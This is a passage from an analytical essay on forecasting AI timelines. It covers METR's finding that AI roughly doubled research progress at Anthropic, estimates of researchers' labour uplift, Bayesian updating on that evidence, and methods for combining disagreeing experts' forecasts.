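The unreleased models helped show that the change was more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one large step in the spring of 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

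METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes almost all of that faster period, and the new acceleration is in addition to it. But people could have found another productive training method since then. The size of such changes is also hard to measure. Several of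 the curves Epoch AI compared fitted the reasoning-model period well, and it could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers are therefore updating mainly on METR's judgement. METR's conclusion is more persuasive because, as Mowshowitz reports, its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

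The assessment also showed how much a public statement can leave out. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private indicators.

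### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She used its published conclusions to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working, and she thinks the result is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years.

For the overall rate of progress to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they supply half of that progress, as assumed earlier, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the algorithmic speedup, which corresponds to a labour uplift of four to nine times under her square-root rule.

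That would be enough to double the pace at first, but the uplift then has to grow to sustain that pace as the easy ideas run out. At the old pace, hiring and new chips roughly made up for the shrinking supply of easy ideas, but Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before. Cotra guesses that after several months at the new pace, the uplift is now about ten, though she would not be surprised if it were much more or less.

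She notes that Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about twelve. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a survey of engineers and researchers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If Anthropic's staff overstated their gains in the same proportion, the figure would fall to between six and eight. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company framed the questions.

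### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa estimated the labour uplift in a different way, starting from Anthropic's (2026) report that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped with nothing else. With the same kind of formula as Cotra's, their total output would then rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

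One objection is that code is worth little without the thinking that goes with it. Kwa replies that an eightfold rise in code rules out the extreme case, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, if Anthropic's researchers use their time sensibly. Suppose coding took half of their time and AI made it instantaneous. They could then do twice as much of the other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

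Even if the bottleneck were slightly looser, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between coding and other work, AI would have to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible. For elasticities from 0.5 to 2, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

The argument depends on the extra code being worth writing. AI may take more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, ten programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value, assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of only about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to produce things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his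 assumptions.

Kwa expects research to go twice as fast at a labour uplift of about 3.5, which seems to conflict with Cotra's figure of ten. The next table separates the reasons for the difference. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a little more influence than Cotra's square root does (an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5).

| What has to happen | Kwa's exponent | Cotra's square root |
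|---|---|---|
| Research on algorithms goes twice as fast | 3.5 | 4 |
| Overall progress doubles, so algorithms improve three times as fast | 7.4 | 9 |
| The same, after months of using up easy ideas | not estimated | about 10 |

Most of the gap arises because Cotra counts progress from larger training runs in the quantity that doubles and Kwa does not. Cotra's doubling therefore requires AI to speed up the rest of progress by more.

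Kwa's reasoning about bottlenecks can also serve as a test of Cotra's square root. If chips for experiments limited research as severely as an elasticity of 0.5 implies, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, so an AI-driven speed-up of 2.5 to 3 would be impossible. With an elasticity of 0.83, a threefold speed-up would take a labour uplift of 12, instead of the 9 that the square root gives. So a forecaster who believes in a serious shortage of chips has to conclude either that the uplift behind METR's doubling is larger, not smaller, than the square root implies, or that METR overestimated AI's contribution.

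A tenfold uplift is also hard to get from coding alone. If Anthropic's code output had reached 20 times its old level by October and AI had given no help on other work, the uplift would be about 4.5. For the uplift to reach ten, AI would also have to make all other work five times as fast, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

METR's next study makes that doubtful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged behind coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at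 scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at both tasks. Still, an uplift of 4.5 is easier to believe than one of ten. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 4.5 would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast if algorithms supply half of that progress. This is below METR's central estimate but well within its range.

### A worked update

Suppose that before November a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that AI would be able to take over all of AI research by the end of 2027. She then reads that outside evaluators think progress at a leading laboratory has doubled. She has to estimate how likely this finding was if early automation is coming, and how likely it was if it isn't. Say her estimates are 40% and 5%.

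A forecaster gives early automation a 20% chance, then learns of a new finding. Out of 1,000 imagined cases, early automation is coming in 200, and 80 of those produce the finding. It isn't coming in the other 800, but 40 of those produce the finding too. Early automation is therefore coming in 80 of the 120 cases with the finding, so her probability should rise to 67%.

That calculation assumes the finding reflects real progress at the laboratory, but the finding might be an artefact of how the analysts measured that progress. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from company revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped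 up because Anthropic became a larger share of the total, which can happen even if neither company starts growing faster.

Suppose the forecaster sees a 30% chance that METR's reading is an artefact of some kind. An artefact would produce a reading this high 20% of the time, whether or not early automation is coming. The likelihoods become:

- if early automation is coming, 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%
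- if it isn't, 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

The finding now appears in 68 of the 200 cases with early automation and 76 of the 800 without it, so her probability of early automation rises to 68 ÷ 144, or 47%. Allowing for an artefact makes the update 20 percentage points smaller, even though she still thinks the reading was more likely than not to be genuine.

She should also trust the reading less. An artefact was responsible in 60 of the 144 cases, so its probability has risen from 30% to 42%. This happens whenever a result would have been surprising if the measurement were sound. She can also estimate how much the redactions weaken the evidence. If Anthropic had published enough for her to start with a 10% chance of an artefact, the same finding would have moved her forecast to 59%.

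The forecaster's possible updated forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the 20% she started with. Before METR reported, she should have seen a 14% chance of a finding like this, which would raise her forecast to 47%, and an 86% chance of no such finding, which would lower it to about 15%. Anyone who would move a forecast much earlier on hearing of an acceleration should therefore move it a little later on hearing that there was none. If she expects the evidence to shift her forecast in one direction on average, she should make that shift before the evidence arrives.

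### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued to follow the faster trend in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

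Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still predicted early automation. If nobody at those companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. Some of them do expect it, so their view must count at least slightly in its favour. The balancing rule applies here too, even though a forecaster may not much trust these sources.

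The forecasts barely changed in August, when Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, the whole group moved its forecasts to 2027 and put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. A year earlier, the group had pushed its dates back because it assumed that AI would give only modest help before it could do all the coding, and the evidence counted against that assumption.

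### When only a few simulations fit

To use METR's result in their model, Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and arrived at a factor of 1.7. Counting 80% of the extra speed in the benchmark estimate gives nearly the same number, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. In a forecast less than three months old, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%.

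The modellers kept the same equations and ranges of inputs, but discarded every simulated run that did not match the new estimate. If they had started with 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7 in time. The dates in the remaining runs make up the revised forecast. This method applies Bayes' rule by counting, as in the example with 1,000 cases, except that each run also simulates what happens later.

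In the runs where AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months later. The dates moved later when the modellers also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May. This excluded most of the original runs, which had climbed more steeply to reach 1.7 and so would have kept climbing faster afterwards.

The group's simpler methods also gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste, without further acceleration, gave July or September 2027, and extending the growth in the labour uplift that employees report gave mid-2028.

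The small number of surviving runs is a reason to be wary of filtering. With enough random draws, a few runs will match almost any observation, even if the model leaves out the real cause. Suppose Anthropic had found a training method that gave progress a temporary boost. The model doesn't include such events, so the only runs to survive would be those in which AI's help had grown unusually fast. That help would keep compounding in the simulation, and the forecast would show the start of an explosion when the boost was actually about to fade.

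Forecasters can look for this problem by examining what the surviving runs have in common. In the median surviving run, AI was as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026. METR's tests of judgement cast some doubt on that, although in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, a Claude model matched human experts at research taste on problems with checkable answers. If the assumption is wrong, the runs reached the right speed for the wrong reasons, and there is little reason to trust their later predictions.

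A forecaster can also calculate how much confidence in the model she should lose. Suppose she was 90% sure of its equations, which implied a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7. If the equations were wrong, she would have put that chance at 20%. Observing such an acceleration should lower her confidence in the equations to (0.9 × 4%) ÷ (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%) = 3.6 ÷ 5.6, or about 64%. More than a third of the weight in her new forecast should then come from something other than the filtered runs.

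A forecaster can find a fault in a model without knowing which way to correct it. If the model's estimate of what partly automated research can achieve is too low, its dates should move earlier. If AI starts helping sooner than the model predicts but its contribution then levels off, the acceleration is real, but full automation may still be years away. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure, but called the work highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

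The filter also assumes much more certainty about 1.7 than METR's evidence supports. At the lower end of METR's range, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast, and counting 80% of the extra speed as AI-driven would give an AI-driven acceleration of 1.24. Presumably, far more of the original runs would match that figure. The modellers could instead have kept every run and weighted it by how well it fitted the whole range, which would probably have given a later median and a wider spread.

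### The report from Google DeepMind

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

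The forecaster in the worked example should count this negative result as well. Suppose she thinks such a report had a 40% chance of appearing if early automation is coming, and a 70% chance if it isn't. Her forecast would then fall from 47% to 34%, which undoes almost half of the earlier update. She would have reached the same 34% if she had read the two reports in the opposite order.

On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both this and the earlier statement could be true, though it sounds like a reversal. If research keeps getting harder, AI could be responsible for much of a laboratory's progress without increasing its pace, because progress would otherwise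 have slowed. This would fit Naam's suggestion that laboratories may need better AI just to keep up. The laboratory could also have sped up after October. We can't tell which happened from a remark in an interview, and a senior executive has reasons to speak well of the company's methods.

The remark makes the October report weaker evidence against early automation. If the forecaster now thinks the report was almost as likely with early automation as without it, say 60% with and 70% without, her probability rises back to 43%. Only one laboratory needs to automate AI research for her prediction to come true, so a steady pace at Google DeepMind does not cancel out a doubling at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's pace matters more for a forecast about the whole industry, where METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers' models may be the better guide.

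### Overreaction and late reaction

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of November's revisions but worried that some people were taking them too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and objected to treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than one possibility. He also noted that past observations are noisy and that, when growth is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can change the outcome a lot.

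He also thought that many of the revisions were months overdue. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the technical document published with its Opus 5.5 model. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A forecaster who had believed Anthropic's figure should have revised her forecast only slightly in November, because METR's report added little except that outsiders with access to internal data had reached a similar view. A forecaster who had ignored the figure was right to make a large revision, even though it exposed an earlier mistake.

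The two estimates also overlap, because METR worked largely from Anthropic's data. A forecaster who updated fully on Anthropic's figure in September and then fully on METR's in November would count some of the same evidence twice. In the worked example, repeating the update that raised her forecast from 20% to 47% would raise it again to 76%.

Forecasters can more easily avoid both errors if they write down what would change their minds before they see the evidence. Greenblatt did this after Anthropic published a survey in which its staff reported a fourfold gain in output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold uplift were real. That figure is the bottom of the range that Cotra later derived from METR's report. He did not take the survey at face value, and asked Anthropic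 to publish the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it.

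## What to make of disagreement among experts

METR's assessment gave every forecaster the same new evidence on the same day, and they still disagreed. Later that month, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Large surveys of AI researchers have pointed to the middle of the century or later for human-level AI. A non-expert reader has to decide whether to average these forecasts, follow one of them, or conclude that nobody knows.

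### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047, according to results published in 2025. Sarma and colleagues point out that a similar survey a year earlier produced a median of 2060. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the two surveys.

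The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks (2047) and jobs (2116) is strange, because machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, which takes time. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Respondents seem to have answered very differently when the question was about jobs instead of tasks.

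In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI's effects on society. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. AI could have an effect that large without outperforming people at everything.

Kokotajlo's group expects much faster progress than the researchers surveyed in 2023. In November the group estimated a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would exist before 2028, about twenty years ahead of the survey's median of 2047. Part of the gap may be due to different milestones, because such an AI has to match top experts only at cognitive tasks, whereas the survey asked about every task. The researchers also answered three years before METR's assessment.

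Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years at 10–20%. In that scenario, AI keeps improving AI research on a fixed stock of chips and perhaps makes ten years of progress in six months. Patel had expected a debate but found that his guests agreed on a lot, and neither thought their probabilities were hugely different.

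In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the risk that AIs take over or disempower humanity in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In 2018 he had been a leading proponent of gradual takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. World output is currently growing far too slowly to double in four years. The two views don't strictly conflict, since the economy could take years to respond to a superintelligence, but his new forecast leaves much less time for the gradual changes he once expected first.

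Few studies have asked experts directly how much AI will speed up AI research. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI divided that research into tasks and interviewed researchers about how far AI could automate each. They described AI partly automating time-consuming engineering work. AI now writes far more of the code at AI laboratories, so those answers are out of date.

### Where the disagreement comes from

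Some of the disagreement disappears when forecasts use the same milestone. The forecasting platform Metaculus has to define AGI in a way that someone can check, which tends to produce a narrower milestone and an earlier date. Its median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, but its definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can also move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

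Experts seem to disagree less about the present state of AI than about its future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and in 82% of more than 9,000 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and rarely over current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology and agreed that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

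The podcast guests discussing catastrophe left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with fewer than a tenth of their factual ones. So a listener can hear two full arguments and still miss the assumption they disagree on. These guests may not be typical of people who forecast takeoff speeds, but the reactions to METR's assessment fit the same pattern.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is a good example of expert disagreement. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became uncomfortable with the position he had endorsed. He points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Kokotajlo's group treats going from there to an AI that rivals experts in every field as one more research milestone. Many people with long timelines think this step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting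 data in other fields, and METR had no evidence about that. Tadepalli also suspects that more computation for experiments contributed to the acceleration.

A forecaster who accepts METR's figures in full should probably change her predicted date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, but how far she changes her date for superintelligence depends on a model of progress that the figures don't test.

Money and reputation may also make forecasts differ. The companies that invest most in AI often publish the earliest dates, which help justify the investment. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against treating the spending as independent confirmation of the forecasts. People who choose to work in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. A bettor with a stake in an AI company could distort a thinly traded prediction market.

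But a self-serving forecast can still be accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected a result in six to 18 months when these leaders promised it in six would have done well, and better than someone who ignored them as salespeople.

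### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a forecaster's conclusion.

| Crux | Main positions | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: can larger versions of today's AI become AGI? | Yes, with gradual improvements; or no, because something such as causal reasoning is missing | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can solve unfamiliar problems that need many steps |
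| Takeoff: how fast will AI improve after it reaches human level at key tasks? | Over years, in public view; within months, perhaps inside a laboratory; or slowly, because of lasting bottlenecks | How much of AI research AI does, and whether the results also come faster |
| Diffusion: how fast will AGI change the economy? | Quickly, because AI will help organisations adopt it; or slowly, because of regulation, habits and physical infrastructure | Possibly nothing until far more capable AI meets these obstacles |

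Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about takeoff. Erdil named the software feedback loop as their main difference, and doubts that the evidence so far justifies much confidence in it. Neither a debate about whether AI will transform hospitals quickly nor another benchmark score would address that disagreement.

Some sceptics combine the first two cruxes. They believe that today's AI lacks something essential and could never invent it, because doing so would take a creative leap that AI can't reliably make. If they are right, AI research could be highly automated and still stall short of AGI. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematical problems by October 2026. This counts against the strongest version of the view, although solving problems that people have posed is different from inventing a new kind of AI.

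The AI laboratories hold most of the evidence on the central disagreement about takeoff, and much of what outsiders hear is researchers' own impressions, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools are much better now, but researchers could still misjudge the size of the gain, which is why METR's access to Anthropic's internal data was valuable.

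### What disagreement is evidence of

When people with similar training draw very different conclusions from the same data, the data must leave a lot to judgement. This is a warning to any forecaster who feels certain that she may be overconfident, because someone equally well informed has seen her evidence and was not persuaded.

If current methods either suffice or don't, one group of experts may simply be right, so the truth doesn't have to lie between their views. The spread between experts is also a poor measure of how far off they could all be, because they can agree and still be wrong. In December 2024, according to Todd, a survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

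More discussion might not reduce the disagreement much. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists spent months debating the risks of AI with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. The two groups still disagreed substantially at the end. They had heard each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments can't have been the main reason they still disagreed.

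Disagreement about a probability may also matter less than it seems. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think that civilisation needs a serious plan for an intelligence explosion, and a 20% chance of an explosion is enough to justify planning. They disagree about whether to pause AI development now, because Erdil thinks it is too early.

### Combining two probabilities

Suppose one expert gives a fast takeoff before 2029 a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. The simplest way to combine these forecasts is to average them, which gives 25.5%.

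Another way is to average the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The first expert's odds are 1 to 99 and the second's are 1 to 1. Because evidence multiplies odds, the appropriate average is the geometric mean, the square root of their product. That gives odds of almost exactly 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

If one expert gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the midpoint between them in log odds is about 9%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't would raise the first expert's forecast to about 9%, and equally strong evidence against a fast takeoff would lower the second expert's to the same figure.

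The choice of method matters most when somebody is very sure:

| The two forecasts | Average of probabilities | Average of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 55% | 37.5% | 36% |
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 0.01% and 50% | 25% | 1% |

The first row is close to the forecasts of Erdil and Kokotajlo, if "above 50%" means about 55%. In that row, the choice of averaging method hardly matters. In the last row, averaging the odds lets one extremely confident expert almost determine the result, and a single forecast of 0% would bring the combined forecast to 0%. That gives a lot of influence to someone who can't have learned such confidence from experience, since no takeoff has ever happened. Averaging the probabilities has the opposite fault, because it keeps half of an alarming forecast however little evidence supports it.

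Averaging odds makes most sense when the experts broadly share a model and each has made some random error in reading the evidence. If they use different models and only one model is about right, averaging probabilities is better, as in the earlier example of a forecaster torn between two hypotheses. Experts on AI seem to differ mainly over what causes what, so the second case usually fits them better.

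But anyone who averages probabilities has to keep adjusting the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose the two experts start at 1% and 50%, for an equally weighted average of 25.5%. Both then learn of a finding that had a 40% chance of appearing if a fast takeoff is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The first expert moves to 4% and the second to 80%, so the average rises to 42%. A forecaster who had adopted 25.5% as her own view before learning of the finding would instead move to 58%.

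The 42% is too low because it still weights the experts equally. The second expert had given the finding a 25% chance of appearing and the first only about 10%, so the second expert's model should now get more weight, about 71%. With that weight, the average is also 58%. Averaging the odds instead gives 29% whether the forecaster combines the forecasts before or after the news.

A forecaster could also follow whichever expert argues better instead of averaging. Sarma and colleagues lean this way. They would rather have decision-makers understand the models behind the forecasts than treat each forecast as a data point. This lets the forecaster check the reasoning step by step, which an average does not allow. But an outsider might mistake better writing for a better argument. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic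 ones (5.9 against 5.5). A longer argument can sound more thorough, although each extra premise is another thing that could be false.

The forecaster can instead weight the experts by the quality of their arguments. If she finds the second expert's case stronger and gives it 70% of the weight, leaving 30% for the first, her combined probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 35%.

### Why averaging dates goes wrong

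Averaging experts' dates is more likely to mislead than averaging their probabilities. Suppose one expert thinks current methods are enough and expects ignition in 2028, followed by a six-month takeoff. Another thinks AI needs a new approach and much more hardware, and expects ignition in 2060, followed by a ten-year takeoff. Averaging their forecasts gives ignition in 2044 and a takeoff of five years and three months, which neither of them expects.

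Neither expert expects that future. The first thinks ignition will be long past by 2044, and the second thinks it will still be well over a decade away. A government that prepared for the average would be far too late if the first expert is right, and would have prepared for the wrong kind of takeoff in either case. A survey median can mislead in the same way. If half the respondents say about 2030 and half say about 2065, the median falls between the two dates, where nobody's forecast lies, and a few extra respondents on one side could move it by decades.

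If some experts expect AI self-improvement to start around 2028 and others around 2060, a forecaster can average the probability that each expert gives to each year. The resulting forecast has a peak around each date. If self-improvement hasn't started by 2035, most of the early peak will have passed, and she can move most of her probability to the later one.

A forecaster should average the experts' joint forecasts of date and speed, not average each separately. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance to early ignition and a 90% chance to a fast takeoff, another gives 10% to each, and both think the date has no bearing on the speed. The first expert's chance of both is then 81% and the second's is 1%, for an average of 41%. Averaging the date and speed forecasts separately gives 50% for each, and multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both.

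Suppose two experts each treat the start date and speed of AI self-improvement as independent. The first gives a 90% chance to an early start and 90% to a fast takeoff, while the second gives 10% to each. If a forecaster averages their probabilities for date and speed separately and then multiplies, she gets 50% × 50% = 25% for an early, fast takeoff, which is much too low. The first expert gives that combined outcome 81% and the second gives it 1%, so the average is 41%. The forecaster's date and speed are now strongly linked, although neither expert believes in such a link. She is right to link them because, if the start comes early, the first expert is probably the one who understands AI, and that expert also expects a fast takeoff.

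### Experts who share their sources

In November 2026, several well-known people moved their dates earlier, and they appear to have drawn partly on the same evidence and on one another. Mowshowitz presents both the revision by Kokotajlo's group and Christiano's new predictions as responses to METR's assessment. Patel also cites METR in explaining why he now expects superintelligence by 2030, and he thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with researching and writing his essay. A day after Patel published his interview with Christiano, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that the interview had added to his reasons for shortening his own timelines.

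Each of these people had good reason to take the evidence seriously. But if METR's measurement turned out to be an artefact, all four revisions would lose support.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this problem. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

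If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A hundred give as much as 1.98, and no number gives more than two would. A survey of a thousand researchers therefore removes nearly all the random error but none of the error they share, such as a mistaken belief they all picked up from the same papers.

Todd describes an error that many forecasters shared. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to the older trend. His own forecasts were often about halfway between the two, which seemed prudent, and most of the experts and superforecasters expected even slower progress. The faster trend continued, so these forecasts were too low, and averaging them couldn't cancel the error.

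Opinions that share a source still have some value, because they show whether people interpret it the same way. Tadepalli dissented, so the readers of METR's assessment did not all reach the same conclusion. Agreement would have been reassuring if they had reached it from different models of progress.

### What track records can show

In the classic study of AI forecasts, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place the event 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing.

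Readers still dismiss current forecasts by pointing to the pattern of forecasters always saying "twenty years", though the dataset was small and many of the predictions were informal. Today's forecasters may be seriously mistaken, but they aren't repeating that pattern. Someone who always says "twenty years" moves the predicted date one year later every year, whereas recent forecasts have moved earlier. The survey median moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus median moved about 37 years earlier in roughly six years.

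Short-term forecasts offer a better test because they can be checked sooner. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events she gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Superforecasters earned their name by doing well on this test, but they underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did. For instance, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on a test of very hard mathematics by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

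Forecasters were too slow about some things, but most of them, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The scenario *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantities they had predicted ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the later METR result implied an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

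These scores deserve some weight, but less than the number of questions suggests, because all the questions cover the same short period and most depend on how fast AI improved during it. Someone who predicted fast progress out of habit would have done well on nearly every one. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel shows how little a single result can settle. A quarter of its experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. September's solution would give the optimists 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49, but it would give a perfect 0 to anyone who had answered 100% to every question.

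Nobody can yet score forecasts of ignition, because forecasters haven't agreed on a test for it and it hasn't happened under any of the demanding tests. Many of the forecasts are also conditional. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027, Christiano's one-in-three chance will be neither right nor wrong, because it applies only if they don't. And if people heed a warning, they may prevent the outcome that would have shown it was right.

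Success with near-term questions may not carry over either. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, he will have shown good judgment about ordinary progress, but Kokotajlo could have made the same predictions. They would learn more from a question on which their models differ, such as how much faster a laboratory's algorithms will improve over the next year if its stock of chips barely grows.

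### When to hold out against the average

A forecaster sometimes has good reason to keep a view that most experts reject. She may know something they don't, as would an Anthropic employee who had read the passages missing from METR's published assessment. She can ask whether the other experts would change their minds if they saw the same information. If they have already seen it and still disagree, it doesn't give her an advantage over them.

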